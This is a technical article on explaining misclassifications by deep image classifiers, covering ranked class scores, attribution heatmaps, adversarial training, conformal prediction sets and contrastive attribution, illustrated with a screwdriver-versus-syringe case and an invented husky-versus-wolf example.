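# Explaining misclassified inputs through the lower-ranked class scores of deep classifiers

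## Class scores, attribution maps and adversarial training

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and computes a score for every class in a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score, and it misclassifies the picture if that class differs from the true class, which is given by the dataset's label. Researchers have many methods for showing which parts of a picture raised a given score, but they mostly apply them to the highest score alone. When a picture is misclassified, this leaves out the score for the true class, which is often nearly as high.

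Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, ran a photograph of a screwdriver through GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe the network in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* and entered it in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1000 classes. GoogLeNet misclassified the photograph as a syringe, giving syringe a probability of 0.50 and screwdriver 0.38, which left 0.12 for the other 998 classes together. It classified another photograph of a screwdriver correctly, with screwdriver at 0.49 and syringe at 0.38.

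The usual next step in explaining why the network chose syringe is to draw a heatmap, an image that marks the regions that contributed most to a score. A heatmap for syringe shows where the evidence for syringe lies, but it doesn't explain the error, because the same region may support screwdriver just as strongly, and a viewer can't tell that from one map. Xie and colleagues therefore also drew the map for screwdriver, using a method called Grad-CAM. The two maps were almost identical, and matching them to the two class names would be, in their words, "virtually an impossible task". From the two maps, a viewer can learn that the network has trouble separating these classes, but not why it scored syringe higher.

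They later gave people much the same task, using a different network (ResNet-50) and heatmap method (RISE). Participants who saw a separately computed heatmap for each of two confusable classes matched maps to names correctly 45% of the time if they had experience with vision models and 40% if they had none, no better than the 50% expected by chance. Yet the photograph does contain evidence that distinguishes screwdriver from syringe, since Xie and colleagues separate the handle from the shaft by contrasting the two classes directly.

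### From features to scores

A deep classifier has two parts. By far the larger one is the feature extractor, which turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the activations. Each activation measures how strongly one internal feature responds to the picture. The final linear layer then turns the activations into one raw score per class, the logit. In the notation of Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, the logit of class $k$ for a picture $x$ is

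$$F_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\, z_j(x)$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, $W_{kj}$ is the weight of that feature for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant for the class, its bias. The product $W_{kj} z_j(x)$ is what feature $j$ contributes to the logit.

All classes share the same activations and differ only in their weights and biases, so a single feature can raise many logits at once. Geng and colleagues looked for the smallest set of top-contributing features that reproduces a network's prediction. In ConvNeXt-Base, one feature appeared in such sets for 534 of the 1000 ImageNet classes, counting only classes where it appeared for at least 1% of the images.

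What decides between two classes $a$ and $b$ is the margin, the logit of one minus the logit of the other:

$$F_a(x) - F_b(x) = b_a - b_b + \sum_j (W_{aj} - W_{bj})\, z_j(x)$$

Suppose a feature for long thin objects has activation 4, and weight 2 for both syringe and screwdriver. It adds 8 to each logit, so it does not change the margin between them. Another feature has activation 1, with weight 0.5 for syringe and 0.2 for screwdriver. It adds very little to either logit, but it moves the margin by 0.3 towards syringe. Ranking features by their contribution to the syringe logit would put the long thin shape far ahead, even though it does not contribute to the error.

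The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{F_k}}{\sum_i e^{F_i}}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the margin: $P_a / P_b = e^{F_a - F_b}$. We can therefore calculate the margin from the published probabilities. In the misclassified photograph, the probabilities are 0.50 for syringe and 0.38 for screwdriver, a ratio of about 1.3, so an explanation of the error has to account for a margin of only about 0.27 logits. In the photograph that GoogLeNet classified correctly, the score for screwdriver is higher than the score for syringe by about 0.25.

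Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just a Black Box* that a feature with the same weight for every class cancels out of the softmax and affects no probability, however much it adds to each logit. They advise subtracting a feature's average weight over all classes from each of its weights, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives a feature with equal weights an attribution of zero. But this compares each class with the average class, so a feature common to long thin tools and absent from cats and churches would still get a high attribution for both syringe and screwdriver.

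Standard attribution methods explain a class's score rather than its probability, which also depends on the competing classes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generates pictures that maximise the score, because a probability can also rise when the other classes fall, and the aim was to picture only the class in question. Shrikumar and colleagues add that contributions to a probability shrink when several features each suffice for a confident prediction. These are sensible reasons to use the score when asking which features the network associates with a syringe. But the score leaves out the competing classes, which are most of what needs explaining in an error.

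The usual measure of accuracy on ImageNet also uses the ranked list of scores. Under top-k accuracy, a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the k highest-scoring classes; top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks, reports both top-1 error and top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the top five. The ImageNet challenge allowed five guesses because each photograph has one label but may show several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of an image labeled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple.

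For VGG-16, a 16-layer network of that family, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* a top-1 error of 30.38% and a top-5 error of 10.89%. The true class therefore ranks second to fifth in about 64% of the network's errors. Some of these will be strawberry-and-apple cases, where the network's answer fairly describes the picture but differs from the label.

### Attribution for any class the user picks

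An attribution method takes a network, an input and one class $c$, and returns a number for how much each part of the input contributed to the score of $c$. For a picture, these numbers can be shown as a heatmap. According to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, $c$ is usually the correct class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, use the predicted class. The two choices produce the same map when the network classifies the picture correctly. If it mistakes a screwdriver for a syringe, they produce different maps, one for each class.

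Neither is the correct convention. The class is a setting that the user controls, and the methods work for every class in the list.

The plain gradient is the simplest attribution map. Simonyan and colleagues take the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, $\partial F_c / \partial x_i$, and use its absolute value as the pixel's importance. Small changes to pixels with large derivatives affect the score most. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass, but the absolute value removes the distinction between evidence for the class and evidence against it.

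Input times gradient multiplies the signed derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial F_c / \partial x_i$. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input were set to zero. The products add up exactly to the score in a linear model with no constant term, but the estimate can be far off in a deep network.

It goes wrong, for instance, where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat from $x = 1$ onwards. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, and so the only input there is gets no credit for the result. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ (for pictures,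 usually a black image), moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum to $F_c(x) - F_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Each map takes between 20 and 300 runs of the network and depends on the baseline $x'$.

Grad-CAM works on internal feature maps instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of these maps, small grids that each record where in the picture one feature responds. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the gradient of the logit of $c$ with respect to every cell of a grid and average these gradients to get the grid's weight for the class. They then take the weighted sum of the grids and set negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The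 result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in VGG-16, so they enlarge it to the size of the photograph. The grids are the same whichever class the user picks, so if syringe and screwdriver give them similar weights, the two heatmaps will look alike. This is probably what happened with the photograph of the screwdriver.

Grad-CAM separates classes well when they refer to different objects. In a picture with a cat and a dog, its map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and its map for "boxer" covers the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps built from pixel gradients were nearly identical for different classes, even in such pictures. They showed 43 online workers heatmaps of pictures that contained two kinds of object and asked which one the map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, a modified form of the plain gradient, and 61% of the time with guided backpropagation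 and Grad-CAM combined. The improvement is modest, given that the two classes occupy different places in the pictures.

Another of their experiments shows that Grad-CAM can produce a convincing map even for a class with a very low score. They altered the cat-and-dog picture imperceptibly until VGG-16 assigned more than 0.9999 to "airliner" and about $10^{-20}$ to "boxer". Grad-CAM for "boxer" still marked the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as a strength of the method, and for locating objects it is. To explain errors, however, readers need to check the scores as well as the map, because a clean, convincing map for a class doesn't show that the classifier came close to choosing it.

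They also drew maps for the correct and predicted classes on images that VGG-16 misclassified. Some of the failures came from ambiguities in ImageNet, and several predictions that looked absurd made sense once the map showed which part of the image supported them. This works when the predicted class has its own object or region in the image, but the screwdriver example has no such second object.

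### Adversarial training

The airliner picture is an adversarial example: an input with a small change, chosen to make the network fail. Adversarial training is the most common defence, and it produces networks whose features and scores differ from those of ordinary ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

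$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $y$ the true class of $x$, and $L$ the loss, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the picture, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The inner maximization finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even with that change.

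In practice, adversarial training alternates between altering pictures and updating the network. To alter a picture, projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the perturbation budget, takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The network then trains on the altered picture with the original label.

The meaning of $\epsilon$ depends on the norm used to measure $\delta$ and on the pixel scale. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\epsilon$ limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Mądry and colleagues used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits, and $\epsilon = 8$ on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

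Their adversarially trained model classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly. The gain in robustness therefore came with nearly three times as many errors on unaltered photographs.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training may be unavoidable, and they construct a two-class problem in which it provably is. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an adversary who can shift every feature slightly can reverse the average and push accuracy below 1%. Any classifier with at least 99% ordinary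 accuracy on this problem has at most 19% under such an attack. A robust classifier can do no better than rely on the one dependable feature, which gives 95% accuracy. The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, which don't have this structure, but the construction shows how two networks trained on the same data can rely on different evidence and so rank the classes differently for the same picture.

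Robust models matter for explaining errors because their gradients look more like the objects in the image. Tsipras and colleagues found that these gradients follow edges and other visible features, while the gradients of standard models look like noise. A map that looks better need not be more faithful to what the network computes, but Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of robust models also pick out informative pixels reasonably well, while those of standard models can fail badly. More robustness does not always help. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), the resemblance peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines.

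## Reading the ranked scores and choosing which classes to explain

A classifier already computes a score for every class, so ranking the scores takes almost no extra computation. The ranked list is worth reading before drawing any heatmap, because confusion between two similar-looking tools calls for a different heatmap than confusion between two objects in the same scene. If the dataset's label is wrong, the network may not have made an error.

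When a classifier is wrong, the true class is usually still near the top of the list. VGG-16 had it in the top five for about 64% of its errors. ViT-B/16, a newer network, does about as well with much shorter lists. In *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity*, Fargion, Dabah and Tirer (2026) used this transformer, which classified 83.91% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. For each image, they computed a set of candidate classes designed to contain the true class 95% of the time (a conformal prediction set, explained below). These sets held 1.88 classes on average. The network was wrong on about 16% of the images and the sets missed the true class on about 5%, so the sets must have contained the true class for at least about 69% of the errors.

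### Four patterns

In the simplest pattern, two similar classes share most of the probability, such as syringe at 0.50 and screwdriver at 0.38. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern for a handwritten 6, where the network gave high probabilities to both 5 and 6. The network correctly ranked 6 first, but the high score for 5 shows how close it came to an error.

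Two high scores can also mean that the image contains two objects. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a horse standing with its handler in front of a trailer. Their network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ranked horse first and truck a close second. The reverse order would have counted as an error, though a fairly understandable one. ImageNet has many such scenes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph labeled "computer mouse" that also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of them ImageNet classes. They add that an image's single label typically comes from the search query that found it, and often doesn't name the most prominent object.

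A reader can't distinguish these two patterns from the scores alone and has to look at the class names, and preferably at the picture. The difference matters for the next step because separate heatmaps will probably distinguish a horse from a trailer, but not a screwdriver from a syringe.

In the third pattern, the labeled class has a low score, and the top class describes the picture better than the label does. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph labeled "pier" that contains a suspension bridge and a cliff. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) includes a digital watch labeled "stopwatch" and a warplane labeled "projectile". Some wrong labels are less obvious. Volkov and colleagues corrected one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a snake that evolved to look nearly the same. They confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.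 A network might well score the two snakes almost equally, and then the list would resemble the one for the screwdriver.

The last pattern is a confident error, with one class far ahead and the true class far down. The extreme case is the altered cat-and-dog picture that VGG-16 classified as an airliner with near-certainty. Networks can also misclassify unaltered photographs, especially when an object is out of place. Engel and colleagues' network classified a small boat on grass as a plane, and they found strong evidence for the plane class that no other class offset. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) describes an image of a lion on a city block that people recognise at once but some popular classifiers get wrong.

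A confident error and a wrong label can produce the same ranked list of scores, but other classifiers can help tell them apart. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, took 66 networks trained on ImageNet, averaged the probability they gave to each validation image's label, and selected the 3.8% of images with the lowest averages. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. So the label is more likely wrong than right if many networks rank the labeled class far down, but if only one does, the mistake is more likely the network's.

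### What causes the errors on ImageNet

People have sorted models' errors on ImageNet by hand several times. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake a few top models made on a subset of images with several accepted labels, where the best models already scored above 97%. They found that nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct predictions. Another 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, and the team collected 68 of these images as a test that future models should pass.

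Those figures are for older models and older labels. Volkov and colleagues have since had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images, with suggestions from AI models, and draw boxes around the objects that a person notices straight away. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show more than one class, and 3.8% show no ImageNet class.

Guo used the new labels to sort the errors of current classifiers. A single ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. The proportion is much higher among images that every network gets wrong. All 66 failed on 1,892 images, and the annotators reached a clear decision on 1,833 of them:

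| Images that all 66 classifiers get wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | 61% |
| The label is right, but the image shows several labeled objects | 26% |
| The label is right, the image shows one object, and no classifier names a class that is present | 11% |

Only the 204 images in the last row are plain recognition failures. The exact shares depend on who relabeled the images. With the labels from ReaL, an earlier relabeling, the share of wrong labels is 69% instead of 61%, and the two sets of annotations agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of ImageNet's images.

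Guo also tested the ResNet-50 on 324 crops of each image. For 90% of the correctly labeled images that the network had gotten wrong, at least one crop produced the right answer. This doesn't prove that the evidence was in the image, because with 324 attempts a network will often name a class that isn't there. The same procedure produced the labeled class for 78% of the wrongly labeled images.

Most errors do not disappear when the labels are corrected. EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new ones, leaving out images that contain no ImageNet class. Their figures imply that about two thirds of its errors against the new labels fall on the 9% of images whose old label was wrong. Some of these images are difficult, like the two snakes. The network may also have learned the same labeling habits from the training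 set, which nobody has corrected in this way. Multimodal language models, which depend less on ImageNet's labels, gained five to six points from the correction.

### When two strong candidates cancel

A high rank normally means a lot of evidence for the class. Engel and colleagues found exceptions. They approximated the network with a simpler model that computes each class's logit from the picture's similarity to every training image:

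$$F_c(x) \approx b_c + \sum_i W_{c,i}\, \kappa(x, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image and $W_{c,i}$ is its weight for class $c$. The function $\kappa$ is a neural tangent kernel, under which two images are similar if small changes to the network's parameters would affect its outputs for both in similar ways.

The weights can be negative. The network learned from pictures with one label each, so resembling the training pictures of cats raises the cat logit and lowers the others. A picture that strongly resembles two classes can therefore end up with a low logit for both. Suppose a picture's resemblance to cats adds 6 to the cat logit and subtracts 5 from the dog logit, and its resemblance to dogs does the reverse. The cat and dog logits are then both 1, and the network ranks frog above them if the frog logit is 2.

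The network classified a white inflatable boat as a frog. Similarity to cats made the largest positive contribution, but the other classes reduced the cat logit so much that frog scored highest. A heatmap for frog or for the true class would show little of this. Explaining such an error also requires looking at negative evidence and at classes that may rank below the predicted class only because another class lowered their scores.

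Engel and colleagues noticed the effect while looking through plots of individual images, and they report it in "some fraction of misclassifications". The analysis also describes the substitute model, which follows the network well but not perfectly. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the correct class was 0.776, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images in the same order. Cancellation is a good candidate explanation when the winning class looks random, but it still needs to be checked.

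### From one list to the habits of a network

A class may rank second for just one image, or the network may regularly confuse it with the top-ranked class. The usual way to check is with a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network assigns images of one class to another. It uses only the top prediction, so it doesn't record when the network almost classified a 6 as a 5. The misclassification likelihood matrix of Sikar and colleagues uses the whole vector of probabilities.

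They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and took the probability vectors of the training images that it classified correctly. The average vector for a digit, slightly adjusted by a clustering algorithm, serves as that digit's centroid. Next they altered the test images with 12 kinds of disturbance, such as blur, fog and noise, at ten strengths each, which together with the originals gave 1.21 million images. For each pair of digits $y$ and $c$, they looked for the image of $y$ whose probability vector came closest to the centroid of $c$. If $D_{y,c}$ is that smallest distance, the entry in the matrix is

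$$L_{y,c} = \frac{1/D_{y,c}}{\sum_{c' \neq y} 1/D_{y,c'}}$$

Unlike the confusion matrix, the new matrix has values for pairs that the network never confused in the ordinary test set, such as 0 with 1. Both matrices show that 7 is prone to being mistaken for 2. The most common confusion in the ordinary test set was 9 with 7, but according to the new matrix, it isn't especially likely.

"Likelihood" is too strong a word for the matrix entries, though. Each entry depends only on the closest of more than 100,000 images, so a single odd example can determine it. Every row also adds up to 1, whether the network often gets that digit wrong or hardly ever does, so the matrix ranks the wrong answers for a digit but doesn't give their frequency. An average distance would probably show more reliably which classes the network habitually confuses with a digit, which also matters for finding confusion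 clusters.

### How many classes to keep

With 1000 classes, a heatmap for every class would be too many to examine. The simplest rule is to explain a fixed number of the top-ranked classes, usually five, following the ImageNet challenge. This makes images easy to compare but ignores how large the scores are. In the screwdriver photograph, the classes ranked third to fifth have a combined probability of at most 0.12, so three of the five heatmaps would explain low-probability classes.

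Another rule is to go down the list until the probabilities add up to a chosen total, say 0.95. The number of classes then varies with the image. Syringe and screwdriver together reach 0.88, and the other 0.07 needed could come from one more class or from dozens. For the altered picture of the cat and dog, the rule stops at airliner. The rule relies on accurate probabilities. If the network is overconfident, a total of 0.95 overstates the chance that the true class is included.

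Conformal prediction deals with this by setting the cut-off on labeled data. Fargion and colleagues describe the procedure. The user chooses a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, for example 0.05, and sets aside $n$ labeled images that the network did not train on. A score $s(x,y)$ measures how badly class $y$ fits image $x$, and the simplest choice, called LAC, is one minus the softmax probability of $y$. The user computes this score for the *true* class of each of the $n$ images, sorts the results from low to high, and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. For a new image, the set contains every class that fits at least that well:

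$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat q \,\}$$

With 999 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. If that score is 0.93, every class with a probability of at least 0.07 goes into the set. Syringe and screwdriver would both qualify, and at most one other class could.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true class with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds for any scoring rule, even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, but the new images must come from the same source as the calibration images (strictly, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information). The guarantee applies to the average over all images, not to any particular one.

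Most images are easy, and high coverage on them can offset low coverage on the hard ones. In the ViT-B/16 experiment, 95% coverage over all images guarantees only about 69% over the misclassified ones. At 90% coverage, the sets shrink to 1.24 classes on average, and the guaranteed share falls to about 38%. Someone who wants the set to include the true class when the network is wrong therefore needs a much higher coverage target than they would accept overall.

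The choice of score also affects set size. On ImageNet with 95% coverage, LAC sets contained 1.88 classes on average. RAPS, which adds up probabilities from the top of the list and penalises long sets, produced sets averaging 3.27 classes.

### Sets of related classes

A small set can still contain unrelated classes. To discourage this, Fargion and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda$ to the score of every class outside the predicted class's group, then calibrate as before, so the guarantee still holds. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 groups of five classes, such as aquatic mammals. With LAC and a ResNet-50, the penalty reduced the average set size there from 3.68 to 3.17 classes. A version that uses the network's own features to measure similarity, instead of predefined groups, reduced it to 2.92. On ImageNet the reduction was small, from 1.88 to 1.80.

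Whether the penalty helps explain an error depends on the kind of error. If the network confuses two kinds of whale, the user wants a set of sea mammals. But Fargion and colleagues prove that the penalty can only remove classes from outside the predicted group, never add them. If the picture shows a horse in front of a trailer, the penalty may therefore remove the second object from the set.

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, go further and build a classifier that explains its sets. Starting from an ordinary network, an optimisation step selects a small number of features, usually 50, and assigns exactly five to each class, with many similar classes required to share all but one. All the weights are 0 or 1, so the logit of a class is the sum of its five activations. Further training then fits the selected features to their classes.

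When two classes share four features, everything in the margin cancels except the two features in which they differ, so a reader can name the difference. In one model with three features per class, the Bronzed Cowbird and the Shiny Cowbird share two features, and a detector for red eyes separates them.

CHiQPM forms a set of classes for a picture by ordering each class's features by how strongly they respond. At level one, the set contains every class whose strongest feature matches the predicted class's. At level two, the strongest two must match in the same order, and so on until only the predicted class remains. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a Bronzed Cowbird whose pale red eye is hard to see, so the eye detector barely responded. Two other features gave clear evidence for a group of black birds, and the model returned that group, which included the right species. A user can see what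 the birds in the set have in common and which feature would have had to respond more strongly to narrow the set.

Conformal calibration determines how far up the levels to go, so the sets have the usual coverage guarantee. CHiQPM is slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the original ResNet-50, at 75.3% compared with 76.1%. How much larger its sets are than those from a plain probability threshold on the same model depends on the coverage. On photographs of birds, CHiQPM needed 1.22 classes for 88% coverage and the threshold needed 1.16, but at 95% coverage they needed 9.05 and 2.41. This is a real drawback for explaining errors, where high coverage matters. CHiQPM's explanations also apply only to its own predictions. If a hospital already uses a ResNet-50 and wants to know why it made a particular mistake, a retrained model with different features can't explain that mistake.

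### Against which class?

An explanation of an error answers the question "why P rather than Q?", where P is normally the predicted class. The analyst still has to choose the contrast class Q and whether to explain logits or probabilities.

The true class is the natural choice for studying errors after the fact, because the error is that the network scored another class above it. But if the true class ranks fourth, removing the evidence for the top class just lets the second-ranked class win, so contrasting the true class with the top class won't explain the whole error. The label may also be wrong. In 28% of the errors made by Guo's ResNet-50, annotators could not find the labeled class in the picture, so this contrast would explain why the network did not choose a class that may not be there.

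Training an explanation method can involve a similar choice of classes. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to produce a mask for every class at once, showing which parts of an image the classifier uses for each. They took the classes present in each training image from the dataset's labels instead of the classifier's predictions, so that the network would also learn masks for classes the classifier missed. They add that predictions might work better for a classifier that often reports absent classes on its training data, though using them would require choosing a threshold.

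Contrasting the predicted class with the second-ranked class doesn't require knowing the true class. If the true class ranks second, this is the same as contrasting the prediction with the true class. Otherwise, it explains a choice between two wrong answers. ImageNet also contains duplicate classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", and a contrast between those two explains nothing about the picture. It is better to merge such pairs first or move on to the next class.

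Contrasting the prediction with all other classes together avoids having to pick one rival. A plain average over the other 999 classes works poorly because nearly all of them are irrelevant. Weighting each class by its share of the probability outside the predicted class works better. In the screwdriver photograph, screwdriver has 0.38 of the remaining 0.50 and would get 76% of the weight, so the explanation would be close to a direct contrast with screwdriver. The weighted contrast is most useful when no single rival stands out, though the explanation is then harder to put into words.

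Finally, the user may have a class in mind. A doctor looking at a scan that the network classifies as benign will want to know why the network did not classify it as malignant, even if malignant ranks third, because missing a malignant tumour can delay treatment, as Sikar and colleagues point out. The user can choose any class, as long as they check its score as well as its heatmap.

Outside a test set, inputs usually have no label, so nobody knows whether the prediction is an error. The prediction can still be contrasted with the runner-up, all other classes, a class the user chooses, or each of the other classes in a conformal set. The last option is probably the best substitute for contrasting it with the true class, as long as the coverage target is high. If the set contains only the predicted class, there is no other class in it to contrast, and a confident error looks the same as a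 correct answer.

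## Contrasting the heatmaps of competing classes

For the screwdriver photograph, separate heatmaps for the predicted class and the contrast class were nearly identical. A contrastive attribution subtracts one class from the other before drawing the heatmap, which leaves out evidence that supports both equally. There are several ways to subtract, and they can identify different features as the most important.

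An invented example with three features is enough to show this. A network that knows only huskies, wolves and flutes receives a photograph of a wolf wearing a harness. Its final layer has no biases and the following weights:

| Feature | Activation | Weight for husky | Weight for wolf | Weight for flute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey fur | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Pointed ears | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
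| Harness | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Logit** | | 4.5 | 2.9 | −2.5 |
| **Probability** | | 0.831 | 0.168 | 0.001 |

The network predicts husky. Fur contributes 2.0 to the husky logit, the harness 1.5 and the ears 1.0, so a heatmap for husky would mark the fur most strongly. A heatmap for wolf would too, because fur contributes 2.4 to the wolf logit.

Neither map explains the error. Husky leads wolf by 1.6. The harness adds 2.0 to this lead, the fur reduces it by 0.4, and the ears don't change it. Without the harness, the network would have classified the picture correctly, with wolf at 3.4 and husky at 3.0.

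### Why separate heatmaps fail

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that increasing a feature's weight equally for every class can therefore raise its attributions without changing any prediction.

In the example, subtracting 1.0 from all three fur weights changes the logits to 2.5, 0.9 and −4.5 but leaves the probabilities the same for every picture. Fur now contributes nothing to the husky logit, and the harness contributes the most. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every picture can therefore have different heatmaps for the same class. The contributions to the margin between husky and wolf are still −0.4, 0 and +2.0.

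Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a version of this for whole heatmaps. They use HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell. If the final layer has no biases, the cells of a class's HiResCAM map add up exactly to its logit. Adding the same arbitrary map to every class's heatmap then shifts all the logits equally, so the prediction doesn't change, whether the added map highlights the animal or an empty corner. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's removes the added map and leaves a difference, which they call a ContrastiveCAM, whose cells add up to the margin between the two classes.

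In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) tested layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a class's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit. On three networks trained on ImageNet, the maps for the top three classes were almost identical to one another and to a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100.

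Gu and colleagues explain that a unit can receive part of the score only if it was active when the network processed the picture. The active units are the same for every class and largely determine which pixels the heatmap highlights. The choice of class affects only how much of the score each pixel receives, which is hard to see.

### Mean, max and weighted contrast

Let $\phi_i^t$ be the attribution of feature $i$ to the logit of class $t$, and let $C$ be the number of classes. Mean contrast subtracts the average attribution over all the other classes:

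$$\phi_i^t - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{s \neq t} \phi_i^s$$

Max contrast subtracts the attribution for only one class, $s^*$, which has the highest logit apart from $t$:

$$\phi_i^t - \phi_i^{s^*}$$

Weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang propose, weights each of the other classes by its share of the probability outside $t$:

$$\phi_i^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi_i^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{F_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{F_k}} = \frac{P_s}{1 - P_t}$$

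With husky as $t$, wolf has a weight of 0.9955 and flute 0.0045. The attributions for husky are then:

| | Fur | Ears | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky logit alone | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean contrast | 1.8 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Max contrast | −0.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Weighted contrast | −0.38 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

Mean contrast still ranks fur first because it gives flute as much weight as wolf, and fur is strong evidence against a flute. That evidence is irrelevant to the error, since the network was never close to predicting flute. Max contrast and weighted contrast both identify the harness.

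Wang and Wang trace mean contrast to Gu and colleagues, who spread the score of the target class evenly over all the other classes, passed it back through the network and subtracted the result. Shrikumar and colleagues advise subtracting a feature's average weight over all classes, which is equivalent up to a constant factor. In Gu and colleagues' tests on pictures containing both zebras and elephants, the ordinary maps marked both animals whichever class they explained, while the contrastive maps marked the right one. But Gu and colleagues concede that the maps for similar classes remain similar.

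With 1000 classes, subtracting the mean of the other classes' logits hardly changes a Grad-CAM map. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) apply Grad-CAM to the difference between a class's logit and a summary of the other logits, which can be their mean, their maximum or a smooth maximum called log-sum-exp. They compared the maps with ordinary Grad-CAM maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, with all maps scaled from 0 to 1. When they subtracted the mean, the mean squared difference between the maps was below 0.001 on every network. On DenseNet, it was 0.085 with the maximum and 0.062 with log-sum-exp.

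Piland and colleagues consider the close match an advantage because they want a replacement for Grad-CAM that is harder to tamper with. But it is a drawback for explaining errors, because a method that reproduces Grad-CAM's maps can't separate screwdriver from syringe if Grad-CAM can't.

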